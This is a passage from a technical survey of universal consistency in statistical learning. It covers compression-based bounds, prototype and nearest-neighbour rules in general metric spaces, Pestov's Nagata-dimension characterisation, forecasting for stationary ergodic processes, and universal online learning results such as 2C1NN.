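The bound comes from compression. A classifier with $m/2$ cells depends on at most $m$ examples: the $m/2$ centres and, for each cell, one example with the winning label. If we fix in advance which examples these are, the other $n-m$ are fresh test data for the classifier. There are at most $(2en/m)^m$ ways to choose them, and a union bound over the choices shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of every such classifier with training error $\hat L$ is at most

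$$Q=\frac{n\hat L}{n-m}+\sqrt{\frac{8n\hat L\,C}{(n-m)^2}}+\frac{9C}{n-m},\qquad C=m\ln\frac{2en}{m}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With 50 cells, a training error of 0.1 and $\delta=1/n^2$, the bound is about 0.27 for 100,000 examples and 0.14 for a million.

Almost sure convergence follows from the split

$$L_n-L^*=(L_n-Q_n)+(Q_n-L^*),$$

where $Q_n$ is the bound for the selected classifier. The first bracket is positive with probability at most $\delta_n$. If $\delta_n=1/n^2$, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that this happens at only finitely many sample sizes.

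For the second bracket, $Q_n$ is at most the bound for any other net, so it is enough to find one good scale $\gamma$ for each distribution and each $\epsilon$. A small fixed $\gamma$ works for three reasons:

- **The data cover most of the space.** The probability of a new input farther than $\gamma$ from all the data tends to zero.
- **The net grows more slowly than the sample.** Countably many balls of radius $\gamma/2$ cover a separable space, and each contains at most one point of the net. Finitely many of these balls hold all but a small share $s$ of the probability. The net therefore has at most a fixed number of points plus about $sn$, for any $s>0$, so $m/n\to0$ and the extra terms in $Q$ vanish.
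- **Votes in small cells are nearly optimal.** Some function whose slope is bounded by a constant approximates $\eta$ on average, and such a function changes little within a small cell. The earlier proofs used continuous functions that vanish outside a bounded set, which are not enough in infinitely many dimensions.

Together these make the probability that $Q_n>L^*+\epsilon$ at most $Cne^{-cn\epsilon^2}+1/n^2$ for large $n$, where $c$ and $C$ are constants. These probabilities have a finite sum over $n$, so OptiNet's risk converges completely to $L^*$. How large $n$ must be depends on the distribution, as in the histogram theorem. Hanneke and colleagues leave rates of convergence open.

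### Proto-NN

No sequence of scales $\gamma_n$ fixed in advance suits every distribution. In infinitely many dimensions, the inputs can be so spread out at scale $\gamma_n$ that nearly every example becomes its own centre, leaving no other examples in its cell for a majority vote. Györfi and Weiss (2020), in *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms*, avoid this by fixing the number of centres instead of their spacing. Their rule, Proto-NN, uses $m$ additional unlabelled inputs as centres and labels each cell by majority vote among those of the $n$ labelled examples that fall in it. It is strongly universally consistent in every separable metric space if $m\to\infty$ and $m/n\to0$, and by the theorem on essential separability it also succeeds in every metric space where any rule can.

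The proof is much shorter than OptiNet's. With the centres fixed, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the $2^m$ unions of cells. For labels 0 and 1, the probability that the cell counts, as shares of the sample, differ from their expected values by more than $\epsilon$ in total is at most $(2^m+1)e^{-n\epsilon^2/18}$. This bound has a finite sum over $n$ when $m/n\to0$. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that, in a separable space, the distance from almost every input to its nearest centre tends to zero almost surely, so the cells also shrink.

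This last step depends on keeping old centres when new ones are added. Suppose the space has two points, $a$ with probability 0.9 and label 1, and $b$ with probability 0.1 and label 0. If all $m$ centres equal $a$, both points share a cell and, for large $n$, the rule predicts 1 everywhere, with risk 0.1. This happens with probability $0.9^m$, and if $m$ grows like $\ln\ln n$, the sum of these probabilities over $n$ is infinite. The risk still converges almost surely, because once $b$ is among the centres it stays there. If the user drew new centres at every sample size, the risk would return to 0.1 infinitely often.

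Györfi and Weiss prove three consistency theorems, all of them strong. The first covers the integrated error for bounded responses, and the second, for classification, follows from it. The third covers every response with a finite mean absolute value, for a version of Proto-NN that outputs 0 in cells with fewer than $\log n$ examples and requires $m\log n/n\to0$. Proto-NN is also faster to build than OptiNet, taking time proportional to $mn$ rather than $n^2$.

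### Why nearest neighbours can fail

The ordinary $k$-nearest-neighbour rule is not universally consistent in every separable space. Suppose a space consists of a hub and a million spokes, with the hub at distance 1 from every spoke and any two spokes at distance 2 from each other. An input is the hub with probability 0.1 and a random spoke otherwise. The hub has label 1 and every spoke has label 0, so the Bayes error is zero.

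With 10,000 examples, about 1,000 lie at the hub, and the other 9,000 are scattered so thinly over the spokes that a new input at a spoke usually has no example at its own spoke. With $k=101$, all its neighbours are then at the hub, so the rule predicts 1, and its risk is about 0.9. Proto-NN with 100 centres puts nearly all the spokes in the same cell as the hub. That cell contains about 9,000 examples labelled 0 and 1,000 labelled 1, so Proto-NN predicts 0 there, and its risk is about 0.1.

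With enough data, every spoke has its own examples and the problem disappears. The rule can keep failing as the sample grows only if the space contains such stars at ever smaller scales. Two properties make this condition precise.

The first concerns averages over balls. Let $B_r(x)$ be the open ball of radius $r$ around $x$. A space has the strong Lebesgue–Besicovitch property for $\mu$ if, for every integrable function $f$,

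$$\frac{1}{\mu(B_r(x))}\int_{B_r(x)}f\,d\mu\to f(x)\quad\text{as }r\to0$$

at almost every $x$. The $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ are roughly a random sample from a small ball around $x$, so their labels estimate the average of $\eta$ over that ball. In the star, a ball of radius slightly above 1 around a spoke contains the hub and no other spoke. The average of $\eta$ over it is nearly 1, although $\eta$ is 0 at its centre.

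The second property concerns how many balls can overlap at one point. A space has Nagata dimension at most $\delta$ on the scale $s$ if, in every collection of closed balls with radii below $s$ where no ball contains the centre of another, each point lies in at most $\delta+1$ balls. In the star, the million balls of radius 1 around the spokes all contain the hub, so the dimension is 999,999 on every scale above 1. The real line has dimension 1. The plane has dimension 4, because five balls around the corners of a regular pentagon can all contain its centre without containing each other's centres, but six balls cannot share a point under that condition.

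Dimension zero on every scale means that the distance satisfies $\rho(x,z)\le\max(\rho(x,y),\rho(y,z))$. If two balls in such a space share a point, one contains the other. An example is the set of infinite strings of letters, with distance $2^{-j}$ between strings that first differ at position $j$.

A space is sigma-finite dimensional if it is a union of countably many parts, each with finite dimension inside the whole space on some scale. One example is the set containing the origin and one point on each axis of an infinite-dimensional space, at distances $1,1/2,1/4,\dots$ from the origin. For each axis point, the smallest ball centered there that contains the origin contains no other axis point, so the set has infinite dimension on every scale. It is still sigma-finite dimensional because it is a countable union of single points, each of dimension zero.

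### Pestov's characterisation

In the June 2026 version of the paper on Nagata dimension, Pestov completes a proof that three statements are equivalent for a complete separable metric space:

1. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, with random tie-breaking, is weakly universally consistent.
2. The strong Lebesgue–Besicovitch property holds for every distribution, and more generally for every locally finite measure.
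3. The space is sigma-finite dimensional.

David Preiss announced the equivalence of the last two in 1983, and Cérou and Guyader derived the first from the second in 2006. Pestov's new contribution is a proof that the rule fails in every space that is not sigma-finite dimensional. The construction nests stars, each with a hub and spokes, within other stars. The hubs have label 1 and total probability $1/2$, while each other input has label 0 and probability zero. For any sequence $k$ with $k/n\to0$, one can choose the number of spokes at each level and sample sizes $n_1<n_2<\dots$ so that, at size $n_i$, each hub of level $i$ very probably appears at least $k$ times in the data, while most of the small regions around its spokes contain fewer than $k/2$ examples. Copies of a hub then make up the majority of the neighbours of almost every input with label 0. The risk therefore tends to $1/2$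 along these sizes under any tie-breaking convention, although $L^*=0$.

By the same theorem, these are also exactly the spaces where the expected risk of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is asymptotically at most twice the Bayes error for every distribution.

The result also corrects an error in the literature. Cérou and Guyader originally assumed only a weak version of the averaging property: for small $r$, the average over $B_r(x)$ is close to $f(x)$ except on a set of $x$ with small probability. That set may change as $r$ shrinks, so every $x$ can be exceptional at some small radii. In their proof, they treated the distance to the $k$-th neighbour as the same for all $x$, but it varies with $x$, and for every $x$ it may be a radius at which $x$ is exceptional. Cérou pointed out the error to Pestov in 2025. Györfi and Weiss still state that the weak condition is sufficient, and Hanneke and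 colleagues state that it is necessary and sufficient.

The Heisenberg group shows that the weak property is not enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to be universally consistent. The group is $\mathbb{R}^3$ with a distance that puts $(x,y,z)$ at $((x^2+y^2)^2+z^2)^{1/4}$ from the origin. Any ball can be covered by a fixed number of balls of half its radius, which implies the weak property. But there are infinitely many balls of different sizes that all contain the origin while none contains the centre of another, and the space is not sigma-finite dimensional. Kumari and Pestov used the original theorem to claim that the rule is universally consistent there. Pestov withdraws the claim because the new theorem implies the opposite.

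The rule can fail even on the real line, under a distance that makes two points close exactly when they are close in the usual sense. The line is still separable under this distance, so OptiNet and Proto-NN remain strongly universally consistent.

### Strong consistency of nearest neighbours

Pestov's theorem is about weak consistency. For strong consistency, Kumari and Pestov prove that in every complete separable space that is sigma-finite dimensional, the risk converges almost surely for every distribution without distance ties. The proof follows the Euclidean one, with Nagata dimension in place of cones. Suppose a data point $z$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of several other data points, and each of these is the centre of a closed ball that just reaches $z$. All the balls contain $z$, so if the dimension is $\delta$ on a large enough scale, $\delta+1$ of them are enough to cover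 all the centres. Without ties, each ball contains at most $k$ data points other than $z$, so $z$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of at most $(\delta+1)k$ others. In the plane this bound is $5k$, slightly better than the $6k$ from cones.

The assumption of no ties excludes some natural spaces, such as the space of strings, where distances take only countably many values and so every distribution produces ties. For spaces of dimension zero, Kumari and Pestov prove strong universal consistency under the 1994 convention, which gives the new input its own random number. They could not extend the result to all sigma-finite dimensional spaces.

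Pestov's remark that strong consistency seems rare rests on the tie-breaking counterexample, which, like the Euclidean theorems, concerns particular rules. OptiNet shows that a strongly consistent rule exists on every space that has a weakly consistent one, though strong consistency may still be rare among all conceivable rules.

### Labels in a metric space

Labels can also lie in a general metric space, with the distance $\ell$ between the predicted and true labels as the loss. The risk is then the expected distance, which may be infinite. Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, study the case in which the labels follow some function from a known class $\mathcal{H}$, so the lowest possible risk is zero. They ask for which classes there is a learning rule whose risk converges to zero almost surely for every such distribution.

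Strong universal consistency can be impossible when the loss is unbounded. Let $X$ be uniform on $(0,1)$, and for each $k$ let a coin toss decide whether the label on the interval $(2^{-k},2^{-k+1})$ is 0 or $2^{2k+1}$. Any finite sample misses infinitely many of these intervals. On each missed interval, whatever the rule predicts, at least one of the two labels would add at least $2^k$ to the risk. For $k=20$, the interval has probability about one in a million, but that label would add more than a million to the risk. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many missed intervals almost surely have such a label, so the risk is infinite at every sample size.

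The general obstruction is an infinite binary tree. Each node holds an input and two possible labels for it, and the two labels at depth $k$ are at least $\gamma_k$ apart, where $\gamma_k\to\infty$. For every finite path down the tree, some function in $\mathcal{H}$ matches every label along it. Tsir Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly consistent rule exists exactly when $\mathcal{H}$ has no such tree. They assume that the input and label spaces are complete and separable, and that the functions in $\mathcal{H}$ depend continuously on a parameter from a compact set.

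The class of lines $y=\theta x$ with slope between 0 and 1, on inputs $x\ge0$, has no such tree. For example, the labels 1 and 4 are both possible at $x=5$, but either one fixes the slope and leaves no choice of label at any other input.

If there is no tree, a consistent rule comes from an infinite game. In round $k$, an adversary names an input and two labels at least $\gamma_k$ apart. The learner picks one of the labels, and from then on only functions with that value at that input remain. The adversary loses on reaching a round with no legal move. A tree is exactly a way for the adversary to play forever. Without one, a theorem on infinite games gives the learner a winning strategy, which ends every game after finitely many rounds. The rule applies this strategy to data:

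1. **Play the game on the first half of the sample.** For each example $(X_i,Y_i)$ in turn, the rule looks for a rival label at least the next gap away from $Y_i$ such that the strategy would pick $Y_i$ over it. If there is one, the rule adds this move to the history of the game. The true function fits every added label, so the moves are legal. A winning strategy allows only finitely many, so on almost every sample path the history stops changing, though at a sample size that depends on the path.
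2. **Find the admissible labels.** Let $K$ be the final number of moves. At each $x$, keep the labels that $\mathcal{H}$ still allows and that the strategy would never pick over an allowed rival at least $\gamma_{K+1}$ away. Two labels farther apart than $\gamma_{K+1}$ cannot both remain, since the strategy would have to pick one of them.
3. **Check that the true label remains.** Suppose that, after some number of examples, the true label were inadmissible with positive probability. Later examples are independent of the history so far, so almost surely one of them would have such a label and trigger another move. Once the moves have ended, a new input's true label is therefore admissible with probability one.
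4. **Divide the inputs into cells.** The admissible labels at one $x$ are close together, but they may lie far from those at another. Let $q_1,q_2,\dots$ be labels that come arbitrarily close to every label. Put $x$ in cell $j$ if $q_j$ is the first of them within $\gamma_{K+1}$ of an admissible label at $x$. All admissible labels in the cell are then within $2\gamma_{K+1}$ of $q_j$, so the loss there is at most $4\gamma_{K+1}$.
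5. **Learn in each cell.** On the second half of the sample, the rule trains a separate predictor in each cell with MedNet, an extension of OptiNet to metric labels that Tsir Cohen and Kontorovich published in 2022. Finitely many cells hold almost all the probability, and the bounded loss limits the contribution of the rest.

The proof of the fifth step has a gap. It cites the almost sure convergence of MedNet, which concerns a single growing sample, but here the training data are examples $n/2+1$ to $n$, a window that moves as $n$ grows. At $n=2,4,8,\dots$ the windows do not overlap, so the training runs are independent once the cells are fixed. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost sure convergence then requires the failure probabilities to have a finite sum, which almost sure convergence on a growing sample does not guarantee. A small change to the rule closes the gap. The loss within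 a cell is bounded, so applying the earlier block conversion to MedNet gives failure probabilities with a finite sum.

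## Data that are not independent

If examples are independent and a weakly universally consistent rule exists, then a strongly universally consistent one does too, because a learner can train on independent blocks of data and select among the resulting rules. Dependent data cannot be divided into independent blocks, and some forecasting problems have a weakly consistent solution but no strongly consistent one.

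### Cover's question

Let $Y_0,Y_1,\dots$ be a random sequence of 0s and 1s, with no separate inputs. The sequence is stationary if a stretch of any given length has the same distribution wherever it begins. A stationary sequence is ergodic if, along almost every sample path, the long-run frequency of every finite pattern equals its probability. Independent tosses of one coin are stationary and ergodic. If someone picks a fair or a biased coin at random and then tosses it forever, the sequence is stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run frequency of heads depends on which coin was picked.

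At time $n$ a forecaster knows $Y_0,\dots,Y_{n-1}$ and wants the probability

$$p_n=\mathbf{P}\{Y_n=1\mid Y_0,\dots,Y_{n-1}\}.$$

Thomas Cover asked whether some rule produces estimates $\hat p_n$ with $\hat p_n-p_n\to0$ almost surely for every stationary ergodic binary process. If $p_n$ depended only on the last ten symbols, counting would be enough, because the observed share of 1s following each of the 1,024 possible ten-symbol strings converges. The problem is difficult because $p_n$ may depend on the entire past.

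Bailey showed in 1976 that no such rule exists, and Ryabko sketched another argument in 1988. Bailey never published his proof. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, give a complete one based on Ryabko's idea. For every forecaster they construct a stationary ergodic process for which, with probability at least $1/8$, the error is at least $1/4$ at infinitely many times:

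1. A hidden chain climbs the integers. It moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 with certainty. From every higher state, and from 2 itself, it climbs one step or falls back to 0, with probability $1/2$ each.
2. The forecaster sees only a symbol for each state. States 0 and 1 show 0, and the even states from 2 onwards show 1. The symbols of the odd states $3,5,7,\dots$ remain to be chosen.
3. Suppose the chain starts at 0, which has probability $1/4$, and consider the first time it reaches state $2k$. It has not yet visited any higher state, so the symbol of state $2k+1$ has had no influence on the data. The next symbol is 0 if the chain falls, and the symbol of $2k+1$ if it climbs. The probability of a 1 is therefore 0 or $1/2$, depending on our choice.
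4. We know the forecaster's rule, so we can calculate how often its estimate at that time is at least $1/4$. If this happens in at least half of the cases, we let state $2k+1$ show 0, and otherwise 1. Either way, the error is at least $1/4$ with probability at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$.

This holds for every $k$. The probability that infinitely many events in a sequence occur is at least the limit superior of their probabilities, which completes the proof.

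The large errors are rare. The chain takes about $4^k$ steps on average to reach state $2k$, so it takes about a million to reach state 20. At a fixed time $n$, the chain reaches a new even state with probability of order $1/n$. The failures of the run-of-ones rule were similarly rare and also recurred forever, but a better rule removed them, whereas here every forecaster fails for some process.

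Ryabko also showed that a short memory does not help if the symbols can take infinitely many values. Suppose the forecaster only has to estimate the expected next value given the last one. Let state $s\ge1$ show the number $L_s+2^{-s}$, where $L_s$ is 0 or 1, and let state 0 show 0. The forecaster can now identify the state from the number, but on first reaching state $s$ it has no information about $L_{s+1}$. By the same argument, the error is at least $1/8$ infinitely often with probability at least $1/8$.

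### Estimates that look backwards

The problem becomes solvable if the target stays fixed. Suppose the process extends infinitely far into the past, and the goal is to estimate the probability that $Y_0=1$ given all of $Y_{-1},Y_{-2},\dots$. As the sample grows, it reaches further back in time. In 1978 Donald Ornstein constructed an estimate that converges almost surely to this probability for every stationary binary process.

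Morvai and Weiss (2011), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes*, use a simpler method from Morvai's thesis. For binary data, it finds the latest earlier occurrence of the most recent symbol and records the symbol that followed it. Everything from that occurrence up to the present then becomes a longer pattern. The method finds the latest earlier occurrence of this pattern, records the symbol that followed it, and continues in the same way. The estimate is the share of 1s among the recorded symbols.

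By stationarity, each noted symbol has the same distribution as $Y_0$, given the pattern that led to it, so the differences between the noted symbols and their conditional probabilities average out. The conditional probabilities converge to the target as the pattern grows, by a martingale convergence theorem.

The strongly consistent methods require enormous amounts of data. In fair coin tosses, a pattern of length $\ell$ takes $2^\ell$ steps to recur on average. If every search took its average time, noting three symbols would require about 2,000 data points, and noting a fourth would require about $10^{620}$. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet (1997), in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series*, knew of no application of these methods to any data set, real or simulated. Their own method guarantees only convergence in probability, and it fixes the pattern lengths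 and numbers of noted symbols in advance. When the data take finitely many values, its data requirement grows only polynomially with the number of noted symbols.

Ordinary local averages can fail even on the backward problem. The partitioning estimate is strongly consistent for independent data. Györfi and colleagues construct a stationary ergodic process with values uniform on $[0,1)$, and partitions that satisfy the usual conditions, for which this estimate fails to predict the next value from the last one. With probability at least $1/2$, the upper limit of its error is at least 0.5. It fails because, at infinitely many sample sizes $n$, the last value can lie in a cell that contains none of the earlier data. The estimate works if the dependence fades fast enough, but hardly any methods exist for checking this from data.

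### From backward to forward

A forecaster can apply a backward estimate at time $n$ to the data $Y_0,\dots,Y_{n-1}$. By stationarity, these have the same distribution as $Y_{-n},\dots,Y_{-1}$, so the forward error at time $n$ has the same distribution as the backward error with $n$ symbols. The backward error tends to zero almost surely, and therefore in probability, so the forward error also tends to zero in probability. The answer to Cover's question is therefore yes in the weak sense.

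Almost sure convergence does not transfer, because it depends on the joint distribution of the errors. The backward errors all concern the same symbol $Y_0$, whereas each forward error concerns a new one.

The forward errors do tend to zero almost surely on average over time:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n|\hat p_t-p_t|\to0\quad\text{almost surely.}$$

To see this for an ergodic process, let $G_N$ be the largest backward error with $N$ or more symbols. Since $G_N$ tends to zero almost surely and never exceeds 1, its mean also tends to zero. From time $N$ on, the forward error at time $t$ is at most the value of $G_N$ calculated with $t$ as the present. By the ergodic theorem, the long-run average of these values is $\mathbf{E}G_N$. The upper limit of the average error is therefore at most $\mathbf{E}G_N$ for every $N$, so it is zero. In the counterexample to Cover's question, the chain reaches a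 new even state only about ten times in the first million steps, which is too rare to affect the long-run average.

For real-valued processes, $G_N$ may have an infinite mean. For any $p>1$, Morvai and Weiss prove that the time average of the $p$-th power of the error still tends to zero almost surely if the values have a finite $p$-th moment. For $p=1$, they require $|Y|\log^+|Y|$ to have a finite mean. A finite mean of $|Y|$ is not enough, because every scheme that succeeds for all bounded processes fails for some ergodic process with a finite mean.

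If the average error tends to zero, the errors themselves tend to zero along a set of times whose share of all times tends to one. The forecaster does not know which times these are. Morvai and Weiss could not find a general way to recognise them from the data and called finding one an important open problem.

### From expected loss to actual loss

An accurate probability at each step also controls the number of wrong guesses, through a strong law that does not require independence. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $r_t$ be its expected value given everything before the outcome. The differences $\ell_t-r_t$ have mean zero given the past, so they are martingale differences. Given the past, each lies in an interval of length 1, which is all that the proof of the bounded differences inequality uses. Hence

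$$\mathbf{P}\Big\{\Big|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n(\ell_t-r_t)\Big|\ge\epsilon\Big\}\le2e^{-2n\epsilon^2},$$

however the data depend on one another. These bounds have a finite sum, so the difference between the average loss and the average expected loss tends to zero almost surely. With 100,000 steps, the two differ by 0.01 or more with probability at most $4.2\cdot10^{-9}$.

Suppose a forecaster guesses 1 whenever $\hat p_t>1/2$. By the argument behind the plug-in inequality, the expected loss at step $t$ exceeds the lowest possible by at most $2|\hat p_t-p_t|$. Since the average of these errors tends to zero, the long-run share of wrong guesses is almost surely the same as for a forecaster who knows the process. However, no forecaster can make $\hat p_t-p_t$ itself tend to zero almost surely for every process.

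Almost sure convergence of the average loss is weaker than strong consistency, even when the examples are independent. For independent examples, $r_t$ is the risk of the classifier trained on the first $t-1$ examples. The run-of-ones rule is not strongly consistent under fair labels, but each time the sample size doubles, the rule passes through only one bad sample size on average, so its average loss still tends to the Bayes error almost surely.

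Weak consistency alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the rule checks for a run only at the sample sizes $2^m$, and if the last $\lfloor\log_2m\rfloor$ labels are all 1, it predicts 1 everywhere until the sample has doubled. If the input determines the label and both labels are equally likely, such a run occurs with probability between $1/m$ and $2/m$, so the rule is still weakly consistent. For large $m$ the checked blocks of labels do not overlap, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma infinitely many of the checks find a run with probability 1. After each such check, the risk is $1/2$ until the sample has doubled, and by then the average loss is at least about $1/4$.

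### Learning under any process

Stationarity is a convenient assumption, but learning may be possible without it. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks which input processes allow learning at all. The inputs $X_1,X_2,\dots$ can follow any random process, the labels are $f^*(X_t)$ for an unknown function $f^*$, and the loss is bounded. Hanneke considers three settings:

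- **Inductive:** the rule sees $n$ labelled examples and then keeps its predictor fixed. Its loss is the long-run average over all later inputs.
- **Self-adaptive:** the rule receives no more labels after the first $n$, but it can update its predictor using the later inputs.
- **Online:** the rule learns each label after predicting it. Its loss is the average over the first $n$ predictions.

A rule is strongly universally consistent under a process if, for every measurable $f^*$, this loss tends to zero almost surely as $n$ grows. "Universal" here refers to the target functions, with the input process fixed. A process admits strong universal learning if some rule, which may depend on the process, is strongly universally consistent under it. An optimistically universal rule is a single rule, chosen without knowledge of the process, that is strongly universally consistent under every process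 that admits strong universal learning.

For inductive and self-adaptive learning, Hanneke finds the exact condition. Take any sequence of sets of inputs, each inside the one before, that have no point in common. The expected long-run share of inputs in the $k$-th set must tend to zero as $k$ grows. (If the share has no limit, its upper limit counts.)

All independent, identically distributed inputs meet the condition, and so do all stationary ones. A process that alternates between two points in blocks, each about three times as long as the last, also meets it, even though its frequencies never converge. The sequence $X_t=t$ fails because the sets $\{k,k+1,\dots\}$ have no point in common, yet each contains all but finitely many of the inputs. Learning is impossible here because every input is new, and the labels of earlier inputs give no information about its label. Whenever the condition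 fails, the space can be divided into countably many cells so that, with positive probability, a fixed share of future inputs keeps falling into cells that the training data missed. If a coin toss fixes the label of each cell, any rule mislabels half of those inputs on average.

Universal consistency is therefore possible for the same processes in both settings. Self-adaptive learning has an optimistically universal rule, but Hanneke proves that inductive learning has none if the inputs come from an uncountable complete separable metric space.

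The nearest-neighbour rule can fail on a process that meets Hanneke's condition, even though some other rule succeeds on it. Suppose the inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and arrive in ever longer phases. In each phase, most inputs are random points in one half of the interval, while a few fall on a fine, regular grid in the other half. The halves swap roles between phases. Let the grid points have one label and all other points the other. At the end of a phase, the grid points far outnumber the random points left in the same half by earlier phases, so almost every new random input in that half has a grid point as its nearest neighbour. The next phase consists mostly of such inputs, and the rule trained up to that point gets nearly all of them wrong.

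We cannot determine from data whether the assumption holds. Hanneke proves that, for infinite input spaces, there is no consistent test of whether a process admits universal learning, in any of the three settings.

### Using each neighbour at most twice

Online learning is possible under more processes. Let $X_t=\lfloor\log_2t\rfloor$, so the input stays at each integer $m$ from time $2^m$ until the next power of two. This process fails Hanneke's condition, and an inductive rule's training data never include the later integers. An online rule that memorises labels makes at most one mistake per integer, so at most 20 in the first million steps.

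Hanneke conjectured which processes admit online learning, and in 2021 offered \$1,000 for settling the conjecture for inputs in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and \$5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal online rule exists. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proves that the conjecture is true and that such a rule exists, for bounded losses and inputs in any separable metric space. A process admits strong universal online learning exactly when, for every division of the input space into countably many cells, the number of cells visited by time $T$, divided by $T$, tends to zero almost surely. Weak universal online learning requires only that the expected average loss tends to zero, and a process admits it exactly when the expected number of visited cells, divided by $T$, tends to zero for every such division.

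These classes differ on every infinite input space. For example, let the inputs be integers, and divide time into blocks running from $2^m$ to $2^{m+1}-1$. Independently for each $m$, the inputs in the block are all new integers with probability $1/m$, and all 0 otherwise. The expected share of new integers tends to zero, so memorising labels is weakly universally consistent under this process. But infinitely many blocks consist entirely of new integers. If a fair coin toss fixes each integer's label, any rule has an average loss of at least about $1/4$ at the end of each such block, so no rule is strongly universally consistent.

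Blanchard's rule, 2C1NN, predicts the label of the nearest neighbour but deletes each data point after using it as a neighbour twice. It predicts the stored label for an input it has seen before. The rule is optimistically universal in both the weak and strong senses.

The limit of two matters because the ordinary rule can repeatedly copy the label of a misleading point. In Blanchard's counterexample, each block begins with a random fraction $D$ whose denominator is a power of two. The block's other inputs approach $D$ so fast that each is closer to $D$ than to the input before it. Fractions of this kind have label 1, and all other numbers have label 0. The ordinary rule then copies the label of $D$ throughout the block, and its error rate tends to 1. The process is still learnable because its long-run frequencies converge. Voting among more neighbours does not help if their number grows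 more slowly than $n/(\log n)^{1+\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$.

Under the same process, 2C1NN deletes $D$ after two mistakes. From then on, the nearest remaining point is the previous input in the block, which has the correct label. The rule therefore typically makes at most three mistakes per block, including any mistake on $D$. Block length grows only logarithmically, so the error rate falls slowly and may still be about 20% after a million blocks.

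The stored data can grow with a limit of two, but not with a limit of one, because each new input would then replace its neighbour and there would never be more than one stored point. Blanchard's proof shows that if the rule kept making mistakes at a positive rate when the target is a ball, the inputs would visit a number of cells proportional to $T$ in some partition. The proof then extends the result from balls to all measurable sets.

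| Setting, for bounded losses | Processes that admit strong universal learning | Optimistically universal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | long-run share of inputs in shrinking sets tends to zero | none on uncountable complete separable spaces |
| Self-adaptive | the same | exists |
| Online | number of visited cells grows more slowly than $T$, for every countable partition | 2C1NN |

### Noisy labels and unbounded losses

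A rule that copies one label fails when the labels are noisy, as the nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$ showed for independent data. With noisy responses, consistency means that the rule's long-run average loss almost surely does not exceed that of any fixed function of the input. In *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022), Hanneke gives a rule that achieves this and requires conditions only on the inputs. Stationary inputs are enough, so the ergodicity assumed in earlier work is unnecessary.

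*Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2022) determines when noise reduces the class of learnable processes. The responses may depend in any way on the inputs, and even on the rule's past predictions. For bounded losses, the answer depends on a simpler problem without inputs, where a rule must predict a sequence of responses nearly as well as the best constant prediction. If, for each tolerance, some fixed number of rounds is enough for every sequence, then every process that admits noise-free online learning also admits learning with such responses. Otherwise, only processes that meet Hanneke's condition do. Classification with finitely or countably many labels belongs to the first case. With two labels, for example, 35 rounds are enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

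Their rule is explicit when a finite set of predictions approximates all possible responses. It groups inputs linked by a chain of nearest neighbours and, in each group, chooses a prediction at random, giving each one a weight that falls exponentially with its past loss. To make the groups long enough, it lets a data point serve as a neighbour a second time only with a small probability.

Far fewer processes admit universal learning when the loss is unbounded. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, prove that a process does so only if it almost surely visits finitely many different inputs, in which case memorising labels is enough. If the inputs keep reaching new regions, the target function can take such large values there that a single mistake keeps the average loss high. This condition excludes even independent inputs that are uniform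 on $[0,1]$.

Blanchard and Jaillet extend the results for bounded losses to unbounded losses by restricting the responses. They require that, for every $\epsilon>0$, the responses beyond some finite size contribute at most $\epsilon$ to their long-run average size. For independent, identically distributed responses, this is the same as a finite mean. A finite long-run average size is not enough, even without noise. For squared error and stationary ergodic processes, their condition holds whenever $Y^2$ has a finite mean, whereas earlier results required a finite fourth moment.

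More recent work also restricts the target functions. In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025), Hanneke and Wang ask which classes of targets have an optimistically universal rule, and for which classes every process admits universal learning. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) shows that, with noise-free labels, every process admits universal online learning for a class exactly when the class contains no infinite tree of a certain kind. This condition is similar in form to the one for metric labels in the previous section.
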